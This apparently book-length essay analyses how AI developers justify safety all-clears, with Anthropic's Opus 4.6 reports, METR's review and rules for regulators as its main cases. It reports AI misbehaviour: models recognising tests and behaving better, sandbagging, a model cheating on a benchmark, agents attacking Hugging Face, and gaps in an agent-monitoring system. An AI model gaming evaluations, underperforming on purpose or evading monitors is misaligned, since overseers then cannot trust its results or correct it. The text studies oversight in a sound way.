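A company has a reason to list dangers in its prospectus, since investors can sue over a serious risk the company omits. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, noted that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's is still unusual. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, and includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Given the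 legal incentive to list risks, readers should treat the length as weak evidence and the specific admissions as stronger. NDTV Profit reports one such admission, that Anthropic cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict.

Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the prospectus plays down the danger. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats getting models to behave as intended as a fairly ordinary problem, and understates what the company would give up for safety. Both readings can be right, because Anthropic had a legal reason to mention every danger and a commercial reason to sound like a normal company.

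It is also unclear what investors want to hear. Anthropic's shares fell sharply on 24 November, the day Axios published the employees' fears, but Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) says that the cause was not immediately clear. One day's trading can't show whether warnings raise or lower a company's value. If they raise it, investors encourage the company to sound alarmed, and if they lower it, investors add to the pressure for reassurance that already comes from the need to sell models.

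## How an AI developer's release declaration is made and what it shows

A developer that releases a model usually explains in writing why it thinks the release is safe enough. This *release declaration* appears in the system card that the developer publishes with the model, and sometimes also in a risk report covering all its models. Anthropic published the first risk report under its current safety policy in February 2026 and expected to publish another every three to six months.

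In these documents, the developer may make three kinds of claim: that the new model did better on safety tests than the last one, that it has not reached a level of ability the developer considers dangerous, or that the overall risk is low. Only the last is a full all-clear, because a model can do better than its predecessor on safety tests, stay below the developer's threshold, and still be too dangerous to release.

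Most of the evidence comes from the developers' own tests. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, while Google combines them with specialists who try to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's documents on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, contain all three kinds of claim. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has examined the reasoning behind one of these claims.

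### Better scores than the last model

On 13 November 2026 Anthropic published a post on how to build safety tests, which Ryan quotes at length in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Anthropic explained that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". It added that good evals, or evaluations, are hard to build.

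Small choices, such as whether the questions are multiple-choice and the order of the answers, can change a safety test's result. The choice of what to count matters more. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on a test that counts refusals, but it doesn't direct a person in crisis to the human help they need. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

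Anthropic also warned against single-message tests, because people usually extract harmful information by escalating gradually. Suppose an old model complies with 2% of harmful messages at any point in a conversation, and a new one complies with 1% of first messages but 5% of later ones. The new model looks twice as safe on a single-message test, but in a conversation of five harmful messages it complies at least once 19% of the time, compared with 10% for the old one.

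Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes a trial in which experts with doctorates had to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus with a model's help. They averaged 6.6 critical errors in three days with Opus 4.6, 5.6 in four days with its predecessor Opus 4.5, and 8.4 in two days with the older Opus 4, so errors fell as the time allowed rose. Anthropic acknowledged that the conditions might explain some of the differences. The trial can't show whether people made more errors with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5 because the model was less helpful or because they had less time.

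A better score also doesn't mean a lower risk. Mowshowitz, discussing a later and more capable model in *Claude Mythos*, repeats Anthropic's point that a model can be the company's best behaved so far and still have the most dangerous failures. People give a more capable model more important work and watch it less closely. If the new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does four times as much harm each time, the expected harm doubles.

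### A danger threshold not reached

Anthropic's safety policy names levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. One of them, AI R&D-4, is the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The company decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached this level. The table shows the main evidence, from the system card and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of the same month.

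| Evidence | Line Anthropic had set | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 hard software repairs | More than half solved | 21.24 solved on average, just below |
| Making a piece of code run faster | 300 times faster | 427 times faster, above |
| Scaled-down research projects | Score of 0.6 | 0.613, above |
| Survey of 16 staff | None | No one thought it met the threshold, after follow-up |
| Pace of improvement from model to model | None | Roughly steady, with low confidence |

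The software repairs belong to a lower checkpoint, whose requirements Anthropic says it has already met. The model scored above the cutoff on both tests in the table that were aimed at AI R&D-4. Anthropic had meant these as "rule-out" tests, which a model too weak to be dangerous would fail. It did not conclude that a model that passed them was dangerous, because the tests consist of short tasks and a researcher's job demands sustained competence over long projects. It relied mainly on the survey, which had no cutoff. Anthropic wrote that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that the margin to the threshold was unclear.

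The speedup result also depended on the choice of scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The model made the code 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, the speedup was less than half as large and would have fallen below the threshold.

Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's first model to pass the rule-out line on all six tasks in a computational biology set, so the company gave more weight to trials with people. For the virus trial, Anthropic had previously said that an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 would be an important warning. After further analysis and talks with experts, it lowered that threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people meet in a real laboratory.

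The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, because 6.6 errors is well above both the old and new thresholds. It would matter for a later model whose users averaged three errors, which would have raised a warning under the old threshold but not under the new one. Readers can see this only because Anthropic published both thresholds.

Anthropic has also used its discretion to be more cautious. In an earlier trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 as people who had only the internet. Although the threshold for stronger safeguards was 2.8, Anthropic applied them because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need. For Opus 4.6, it prepared a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed AI R&D-4.

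In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), about the company's second report, published in August, Mowshowitz predicts that developers will keep changing their thresholds or finding ways round them when a model crosses one harmlessly. He also expects them to keep acting as if a model had crossed a threshold when it is below the threshold but plainly risky. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions seem good so far, but he wants both companies to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count.

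If an AI developer fixed the threshold and the test in advance and kept to both, a regulator could work out how often a dangerous model would pass. If the developer decides afterwards which results count, "threshold not reached" is a summary of the developer's judgement, and the regulator has to ask how good and how impartial that judgement is.

### Overall risk "low"

In February Anthropic rated the risk from four threats. It rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel weapons low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

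The company attached no probabilities to these grades. A regulator with an action threshold of 1% would not know whether "very low" was low enough, since it could mean 0.1% or 2%. As with any coarse grade, it is useful to ask how high the risk could be within it.

A grade also depends on which threats the developer assesses. Cyberattacks were not among the four, and Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for them. Yet the company said Opus 4.6 had saturated all its current cyber tests, so the tests could no longer track progress. Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic still left cyberattacks off the list in August.

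Anthropic assessed both the risk its models add beyond that from other developers' models and the total risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. The second measure matters when several companies sell similar models, because the first can miss risk that they create together. If five models would each help a would-be attacker equally, removing any one would change almost nothing, so each company could truthfully say that it adds almost no risk.

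In the February report, Anthropic also weighed the benefits of its work, writing that the work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. In terms of the running example, the company had estimated C, the cost of blocking, on the regulator's behalf. A regulator that cared less about Anthropic's position in the industry would put C lower, and so would act at a lower probability of danger.

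In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misalignment here roughly means that a model does things its makers would find unethical or clearly objectionable. The risk from automated research was also rated "low" by then, according to Webull, and Anthropic was less confident than before that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

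Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's individual arguments about misalignment supported a risk rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because it was less certain of them. He agrees with the extra caution but not with how Anthropic built its argument. The company lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. Mowshowitz argues that because Anthropic had prepared for exactly those eight, its success with them is weak evidence about dangers it did not foresee.

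### METR's review of the automated research claim

Anthropic worries about automated research because rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries or lead to AI systems that nobody can control. In its February report, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe in this way. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that AI research could serve as an early proxy for other fields, so a model that fell short there was unlikely to automate research elsewhere.

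METR examined this argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Its staff began the official review on 6 March, saw some material Anthropic had not published, and sent the company a list of disagreements before they finished. They thought the second step was probably right, but that Anthropic should have argued for it explicitly, ideally with evidence from other fields.

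They mainly criticized the first step, which rested mostly on the staff survey. Anthropic had asked 16 technical employees whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job.

Some of these last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, for example that the model couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and wrote in the system card that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the Risk Report, the result became "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

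METR found several reasons to doubt that result:

- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would both have chosen it.
- The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed stronger safeguards. The table containing the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
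- From its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR doubted that people can judge such effects accurately, especially the most that a model they have hardly used could achieve.
- One of the five never directly answered that the model was below the threshold. The accurate summary was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer the question.

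METR thought it a minor issue that only the employees with worrying answers got a second conversation. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, although it saw only summaries of these exchanges. But following up only on worrying answers can distort the count even if nobody feels pressure. Suppose that eight of the 16 believe the model meets the threshold and eight believe it doesn't, and that two people in each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The mistakes cancel out, so the survey correctly shows eight on each side. If the company then asks only the eight who ticked the worrying box to think again, two of them correct their mistake, but the two who wrongly ticked the reassuring box are never asked, so the worrying count falls to six.

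METR also questioned whether full automation was the right thing to rule out. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research but was uncertain whether this alone was enough to call the risk low.

Anthropic replied that the employee who hadn't answered the question "was clearly answering something different". METR still expected Anthropic to revise its report to make the missing answer clear and to add that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, a word the report had left out. METR assumed these changes in a second version of its review and dropped its objections to how Anthropic had presented the evidence. It kept its objections to the reasoning, because they concerned what the survey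 could show.

METR (2026), which published both versions in May, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". On that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was persuaded by its own measurements of the model and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR had used a similar argument in its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage. It agreed with that report's conclusion too, but found several of the supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

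Months of public use can support a grade in May, but Anthropic didn't have this evidence when it released the model in February. Evidence from public use always comes too late for a release decision. A limited release or closely monitored internal use can provide some of this evidence earlier, if the harm would show up quickly and in a small group of users.

### The survey as a likelihood ratio

METR did not calculate how much the survey should change anyone's mind, but a regulator could do so with the rule for updating on a message. The regulator might assume an initial probability of 10% that Opus 4.6 had the dangerous ability, and that a survey like Anthropic's would clear 95% of models without the ability and 50% of models with it. Nobody could have measured the 50%, because no model was known to have the ability.

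The likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53. The odds of danger fall from 1/9 to about 1/17, and the probability from 10% to 5.5%. On these assumptions, the survey cuts the regulator's estimate of the probability of danger by a little less than half, which is useful but leaves it well above "very low".

To bring the probability down to 1%, the survey would have to clear at most 8.6% of dangerous models. That would be hard for a survey that gives the same result whether staff put the chance at 40% or 0.1%. METR recommended adding an answer such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage. A dangerous model would then be less likely to get the most reassuring answer from everyone, which would lower the likelihood ratio.

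The employees who gave the 15 reassuring answers worked for the same company, used the same model with the same tools and read the same leading questions, so if one of them underestimated the model, the others probably did too. Their answers therefore shouldn't be counted as 15 independent pieces of evidence. If they were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 0.53, the probability of danger would fall to less than one in 100,000. METR mentioned the small sample as a minor issue. A survey of 160 people would have reduced the effect of individual quirks, but not of shared mistakes.

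The regulator should also count the tests that Opus 4.6 passed. Suppose 80% of models with the dangerous ability would score above Anthropic's two lines for research tasks, compared with 40% of models without it. Scoring above the lines then doubles the odds of danger. If the regulator's estimate before any testing was 10%, the tests raise it to 18% and the survey lowers it to 10.5%. A reader who considers only the survey, because the developer says the earlier tests are no longer informative, leaves out the increase from the tests. Those tests may no longer be able to rule out a danger, but high scores on them can still be evidence of one.

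The outside evidence is much stronger if people would usually have noticed a dangerous ability. Suppose only one in ten models with the ability would go months in public use without a credible report of it. The lack of reports alone then lowers the probability from 10% to 1.1%, and adding the survey lowers it to 0.6%. A regulator that acts when the probability exceeds 1% would have had reason to accept the all-clear in May, but not in February, when it had only the survey.

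### Other criticisms of evaluation reports

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, made a broader complaint in a post titled *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He ended by asking companies to report their results and "explain how they interpret" them. He also wanted more effort to draw out models' full abilities in testing, and some hard accountability, though he recognised that these would cost more.

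One of the biology tests in the Opus 4.6 system card shows why the interpretation matters. The model scored 60.3% on a set of questions about unusual biological knowledge, up from 52.4% for Opus 4.5. Biologists with doctorates had scored 14% on some of the same questions. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear how any score on this test relates to the danger, or where a pass mark should go, so it did not treat the test as strong evidence of safety. This explanation is more informative than the score alone, which might look alarming next to the experts' result, but it also means the test could hardly have changed the release decision.

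Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 with the safeguards it chose, but in *Claude Opus 4.6* he described the company's process as "breaking down" and not on track to reliably give the right answer for a more capable successor. METR likewise accepted the conclusion but not the method. A run of correct all-clears is weak evidence for a method when most of the models were safe anyway. If 95% of models had been safe, a developer that cleared every one without testing would have been right 95% of the time.

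### When a model recognises the test

All this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its alignment tests as tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation" (quoted in Tangermann, *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*). In its 2026 risk reporting, Anthropic also raised the concern that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, and that they might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, when a test measures a dangerous ability (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Business Standard).

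An all-clear can be much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test. The test in the running example is right three times in four, so a dangerous model normally gets a clean result 25% of the time. If the model recognises the test half the time and then behaves perfectly, that rises to 62.5%. A clean result then lowers the regulator's probability of danger from 30% to only 26%, instead of to 12.5%.

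Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 by using a model to check a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts. Mowshowitz objected that this works only if a model's visible reasoning shows when it is hiding its abilities. That may be true of current models, but he thinks it could stop being true when it matters most.

A test can also be too short. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing whether Claude Mythos Preview behaved as intended before letting its staff use it widely. According to *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of the model's system card, these tests found no evidence of consistently harmful goals. They missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared later, when staff used the model under monitoring.

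A model may help run its own tests. Anthropic wrote that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that evaluated the model and to analyse the results. It didn't think this had posed a significant risk, because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. But that finding came partly from the same evaluations, so it would not much reassure a reader who doubted them.

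### What the developers can say in their defence

Developers can answer that they publish much that counts against them. Almost everything that METR and Mowshowitz criticised about Opus 4.6 came from Anthropic's own documents or from material it had agreed to share. The system card gave the survey's original 11–3–2 split, called the case against the danger tenuous and disclosed that the model had been used on its own tests. Mowshowitz had been sceptical about risk reports, but the August one changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. When a critic questioned what the company stood for, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited its reports and system cards among the things it had done. Mowshowitz agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the items on Amodei's list came at a substantial cost.

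The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure that undermines an earlier all-clear. In February, Anthropic named real-time filters among the safeguards that kept the risk from known weapons very low. It later reported that these filters had not covered conversations between contractors and its models, and that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got hired by one of its suppliers.

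Anthropic then had a model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real risk. Outsiders cannot check the search, but a company that wanted only to reassure would have had little reason to mention the gap.

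The companies also correct smaller errors. Anthropic (2026) lowered one of Opus 4.6's scores from 53.1% to 53.0% after finding three more cases in which the model had cheated. In the *System Card* for Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that it had trained the model on more of a public puzzle set than it first stated. Both corrections went against the company's interest, though they have little to do with danger.

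As the theory of selective disclosure predicts, admissions of this kind show that what the developer published is probably true, but not that it published everything. Mowshowitz's good opinion of the August report depends on the assumption that Anthropic is not "silently omitting the worst of it". A developer also can't disclose what it hasn't noticed. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the first of several incidents during the company's tests happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If OpenAI had said nothing, Anthropic might not have found the incidents, and its August report might have been more reassuring but just as sincere.

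The developers' other defence is that outsiders can check some of their claims, because anyone can test a model once it is on sale. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Claims about abilities are even easier to check when an independent body runs the test. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation scored Opus 4.6 on its private puzzles, so Anthropic couldn't have trained the model on them.

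What happens inside a company is much harder for outsiders to check. They can't repeat a survey of its staff or read the follow-up messages, and even METR saw only summaries of these. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, shows that outsiders can do some of this checking when companies take part. The August report said that Anthropic had a model, "Model 2", that was more capable than any it sold and that it did not plan to release. No customer or independent tester could try it, so the public had to rely on Anthropic's own account of how dangerous it was.

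## Rules that make an all-clear carry more information

A rule can improve an all-clear by lowering the share of dangerous systems that receive it. A rule that leaves that share unchanged and only makes people more willing to believe the announcement doesn't help an audience that already understands the sender. The third-party honesty rating described earlier is this second kind of rule. It lets the company resume releases but leaves the regulator's average loss at 1.

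### A stricter standard, fixed in advance

Suppose the regulator announces that it will accept an all-clear only if it leaves at most a 2% probability of danger, although its own losses would justify accepting 10%. Substituting 0.02 for t in the formula for q gives 0.014/0.294, or 1/21, so the company now clears about 5% of dangerous models instead of 26%. It complies because it still gets 71% of its models released, and it would get none released if it refused.

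| Highest probability of danger the regulator accepts | Dangerous models cleared | Models released | Regulator's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 78% | 1 |
| 5% | 12% | 74% | 0.63 |
| 2% | 5% | 71% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 2% | 71% | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0% | 70% | 0.30 |

The regulator gets almost all of the gain. Moving from 10% to 2% means the company releases seven fewer models in every 100, and it cuts the regulator's loss by more than half.

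The regulator would rather break its own rule when a company submits a model with an 8% probability of danger, because it loses 1 by blocking the model and 0.8 on average by releasing it. The same is true of every model between 2% and 10%. A company that expects the regulator to break the rule will go back to clearing 26% of dangerous models, and the regulator's loss will go back to 1.

The regulator loses 0.2 on that one model if it holds firm, but it loses 0.57 on every later model if it gets a reputation for giving in. A regulator that expects to see many models therefore has a good reason to hold firm. One that handles a single very important model lacks that reason and would need a law that binds it to a fixed number.

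All this assumes that tests are free. Suppose that any test, however accurate, costs the company three quarters of what a release is worth. Under the 2% standard the company has only a 71% chance of a release, so it doesn't test, and the regulator blocks every model and loses 1. The strictest standard at which the company still tests is about 6.7%, which gives it a 75% chance of a release. The regulator's average loss is then 0.75, so it does better under the more lenient standard.

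Henry and Ottaviani's model of drug approval, described earlier, leads to the same advice, and the company gains from the lower standard too. Henry and Ottaviani also describe a 2017 paper by McClellan in which the regulator keeps its initial standard while results are good and lowers it if they turn bad, so that the company keeps going.

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) finds, however, that a lenient standard doesn't always help companies that also choose how much evidence to collect. Loosening the standard can lower a company's chance of passing if the cost of extra evidence rises faster than the revenue the company expects from it.

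### Making a false pass unprofitable

So far, the company has learned whether its model is dangerous from the test, along with everyone else. But a company that already knows its model is dangerous might still submit it and hope for a false pass. If the test costs $5 million and a release is worth $1 billion, submitting the model is profitable on average when the chance of a false pass is above 0.5%. Below that, the company would expect to lose money and won't submit it.

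Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, proved that a regulator can choose its pass mark by keeping a bad product's chance of passing no higher than the cost of the test divided by what approval is worth to the company. Statisticians usually set that chance at 5% or 1% by convention, while Tetenov's rule gives a reason for a particular number. The rule suits a regulator that doesn't know how many potential applicants have bad products, or that thinks the supply of bad products is almost unlimited. In Tetenov (2016), *An economic theory of statistical testing*, the rule gives a level of around 15% for an average late-stage drug trial.

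The same test can screen well or badly depending on how much passing is worth. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trial that costs $10 million and passes 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it has no reason to run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. Cutting the chance of a false pass to 0.5% makes the trial unprofitable for ineffective drugs even when approval is worth $1 billion.

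This kind of rule lowers the share of dangerous systems that get an all-clear, mostly before any test takes place. But if the rule works and only companies with safe products apply, then any failed test must be a false alarm, and the regulator will be tempted to approve the product anyway. Once companies learn that failing doesn't matter, those with bad products will start applying again. Tetenov therefore has the regulator commit to its rule.

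Deterrence is weaker against a company that doubts its model is safe but doesn't know it is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model passes the test 0.4% of the time, a safe model always passes, and the company thinks its model has a 1% chance of being safe. The test costs $5 million and the company expects to make about $14 million from releases, so it takes the test. If the model passes, it still has a 28% chance of being dangerous.

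Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, worked out how strict a rule must be to cover such companies. A company that runs the test must expect to pass at least as often as the cost divided by the prize, or it would lose money. Here that is 0.5% of the time. Dangerous models account for at most the false pass rate. Dividing one by the other gives

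share of passes that are dangerous ≤ false pass rate × value of release / cost of test.

To keep that share at 10% or less, the false pass rate must be no higher than 0.05%, a tenth of the rate that deters only companies certain of the danger. For a share of 2%, the limit is 0.01%. The regulator doesn't need its own prior, because it can infer something about the company's beliefs from its willingness to pay for the test.

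Bates and colleagues applied the bound to US drug approval, assuming the required trials cost $50 million. If the regulator requires two successful trials, an ineffective drug passes 0.0625% of the time. For a drug worth $1 billion, at most 1.25% of approvals would be ineffective drugs, and for one worth $10 billion, at most 12.5%. For one worth $100 billion there is no bound, since a company could expect to make $13 million by testing a drug it knew to be ineffective. The calculation leaves out other regulatory checks.

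A leading AI model may be worth billions to its developer, and a safety test costs little by comparison, so the false pass rate would have to be tiny. Nobody can measure such a rate for a danger that no known model has yet shown. Tetenov's company must pay before it sees any data, but an AI company may be able to run a close copy of the official test in private and pay for the real one only when it expects to pass. A large non-refundable fee for each submission would make it more expensive to submit a model in the hope that it passes, but it wouldn't stop private test runs.

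Companies that may stop testing whenever they like need a different rule. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, showed that their reward must follow a running score of the evidence whose average for a dangerous product is at most 1, no matter when the company stops. One such score is how many times more probable the results are if the product is safe than if it is dangerous. A dangerous product has at most a one-in-200 chance of ever reaching a score of 200, so if a release worth $1 billion requires that score, the chance of winning it is worth at most $5 million on average to the product's maker before testing begins.

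In the running example, a lead of five clean results on the three-in-four test gives a score of 3⁵, or 243, and only one dangerous model in 243 ever reaches that score. If the company pays $5 million at the start, it loses money on average by submitting a model it knows to be dangerous, even if it can test for as long as it likes.

The regulator can also split the reward, for example by allowing a limited release worth $200 million at a lead of four and the remaining $800 million at a lead of six. The developer of a dangerous model would earn on average about $2.5 million from the first stage and $1.1 million from the second, which together are still less than the entry fee.

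### Registering tests before running them

A company that must register each test before running it can't quietly drop the failures. For drug trials, registration means putting the design and the main outcome to be measured on a public list.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, after trial registration became common, two (8%) did. The mix of placebo and active comparisons didn't change, and industry co-sponsorship made no difference to the results.

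The timing fits the idea that researchers had been choosing their outcomes after seeing the data, but it doesn't prove this, because other things also changed around 2000. For instance, heart patients were getting better ordinary care, which left a new drug less room to help.

Comparing trials from the same period avoids part of this problem. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports that 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) had favourable findings, compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). The unregistered group is small, and researchers who skip registration may differ in other ways. The gap was smaller, and not statistically significant by the study's standard, when the comparison group included trials that registered too late to rule out a change of outcome.

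Whether registration lowers the false all-clear rate depends on the audience. Suppose the company has a test that clears every safe model and 26% of dangerous ones. It runs the test up to five times in private and publishes any pass. A regulator that assumes a single run will accept the result, and 78% of dangerous models will get the all-clear. The true probability that a model is dangerous after a pass is then 25%. Registration lowers the share of dangerous models cleared to 26% and the probability of danger after a pass to 10%.

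A regulator that had allowed for the hidden runs would gain nothing from registration alone, because the company would already have published a stricter test to make up for them. But registration would let this regulator enforce a 2% standard, because the regulator could see how many attempts the company made to get a pass.

The register must also say which tasks the test will use, what counts as a pass and when testing will stop, or the company can still choose these afterwards. Enforcement would be harder for AI than for drugs. A trial with hundreds of patients leaves traces outside the company, while a developer can test a model many times in an afternoon on its own computers, so someone would have to check the developer's logs.

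### Outside testers

Outside evaluators have usually tested AI models by sending them questions through an interface and reading the answers. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should instead work inside the company, with roughly the access of an employee who does similar work. They compare this with the inspectors who work permanently at American nuclear plants and the largest American banks.

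In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One bug left some of the agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. That visit was more limited because the investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

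Access of this kind can lower the share of dangerous systems that pass, since evaluators can check what the developer's own tests don't cover. Charnock and colleagues cite a warning from the evaluator Apollo Research that signs of a model secretly pursuing its own aims may increase during training and then disappear, so that a test of the finished model finds nothing. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model's output mentioned that it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who can examine versions saved during training might see such a change.

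The developer can undo much of this by deciding when the evaluators come. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good news. A fixed timetable removes that choice but gives the developer time to tidy up. Surprise visits avoid both problems, but they are expensive and companies may not accept them voluntarily. The paper recommends that evaluators be present permanently, with a review every few months as a stopgap. It also recommends that developers either give evaluators any information they ask for or tell them the specific reason for withholding it.

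An all-clear carries less information if the developer can block unfavourable reports. Suppose a developer hires three independent evaluators, each right three times in four, and publishes only favourable reports. A dangerous model gets at least one favourable report 58% of the time and a safe one 98% of the time. If a reader who knows the arrangement starts with a 30% probability of danger, learning that at least one favourable report was published should lower it to 20%, compared with 12.5% if there had been only one evaluator.

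If the developer must at least disclose that three reviews took place, and only one report appears, the reader can infer that the other two were unfavourable, and the probability rises to 56%. Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause of this kind, which would let the developer suppress a review's findings but not its purpose and dates. They worry that the public might be reassured by the mere fact that a review took place, but a reader who knows that favourable reports always appear should take an unpublished review as a warning.

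When METR reviewed Anthropic's claim about automated research, Anthropic could remove sensitive passages or block publication. It did neither, although METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly from the start that the review was under way, so people could have noticed if it was never published. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions only.

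Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting employee-like access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what the six-person team publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

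UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator rights, with only METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A favourable report from the lowest tier is therefore weaker evidence than the same report from METR, even if both evaluators are equally careful.

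OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks they are good choices, but that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Independent evaluators can also become lenient, because they may hope for more work from the developer or a job there. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed, and they don't want any payment to depend on the findings. Rotating staff would also help, but few people have the necessary skills, and each newcomer has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

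A report can be honest and public and still have no effect on a release. The paper proposes that evaluators take serious concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to the government. Only the government is an audience in the sense used here, one that can act against the company's wishes. In the running example, a regulator with its own three-in-four test made the company cut its false all-clears from 26% to 9% without using the test. An evaluator could have a similar effect if its findings reached the regulator directly, but not if it reported only to the company.

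### Liability, fines and trial releases

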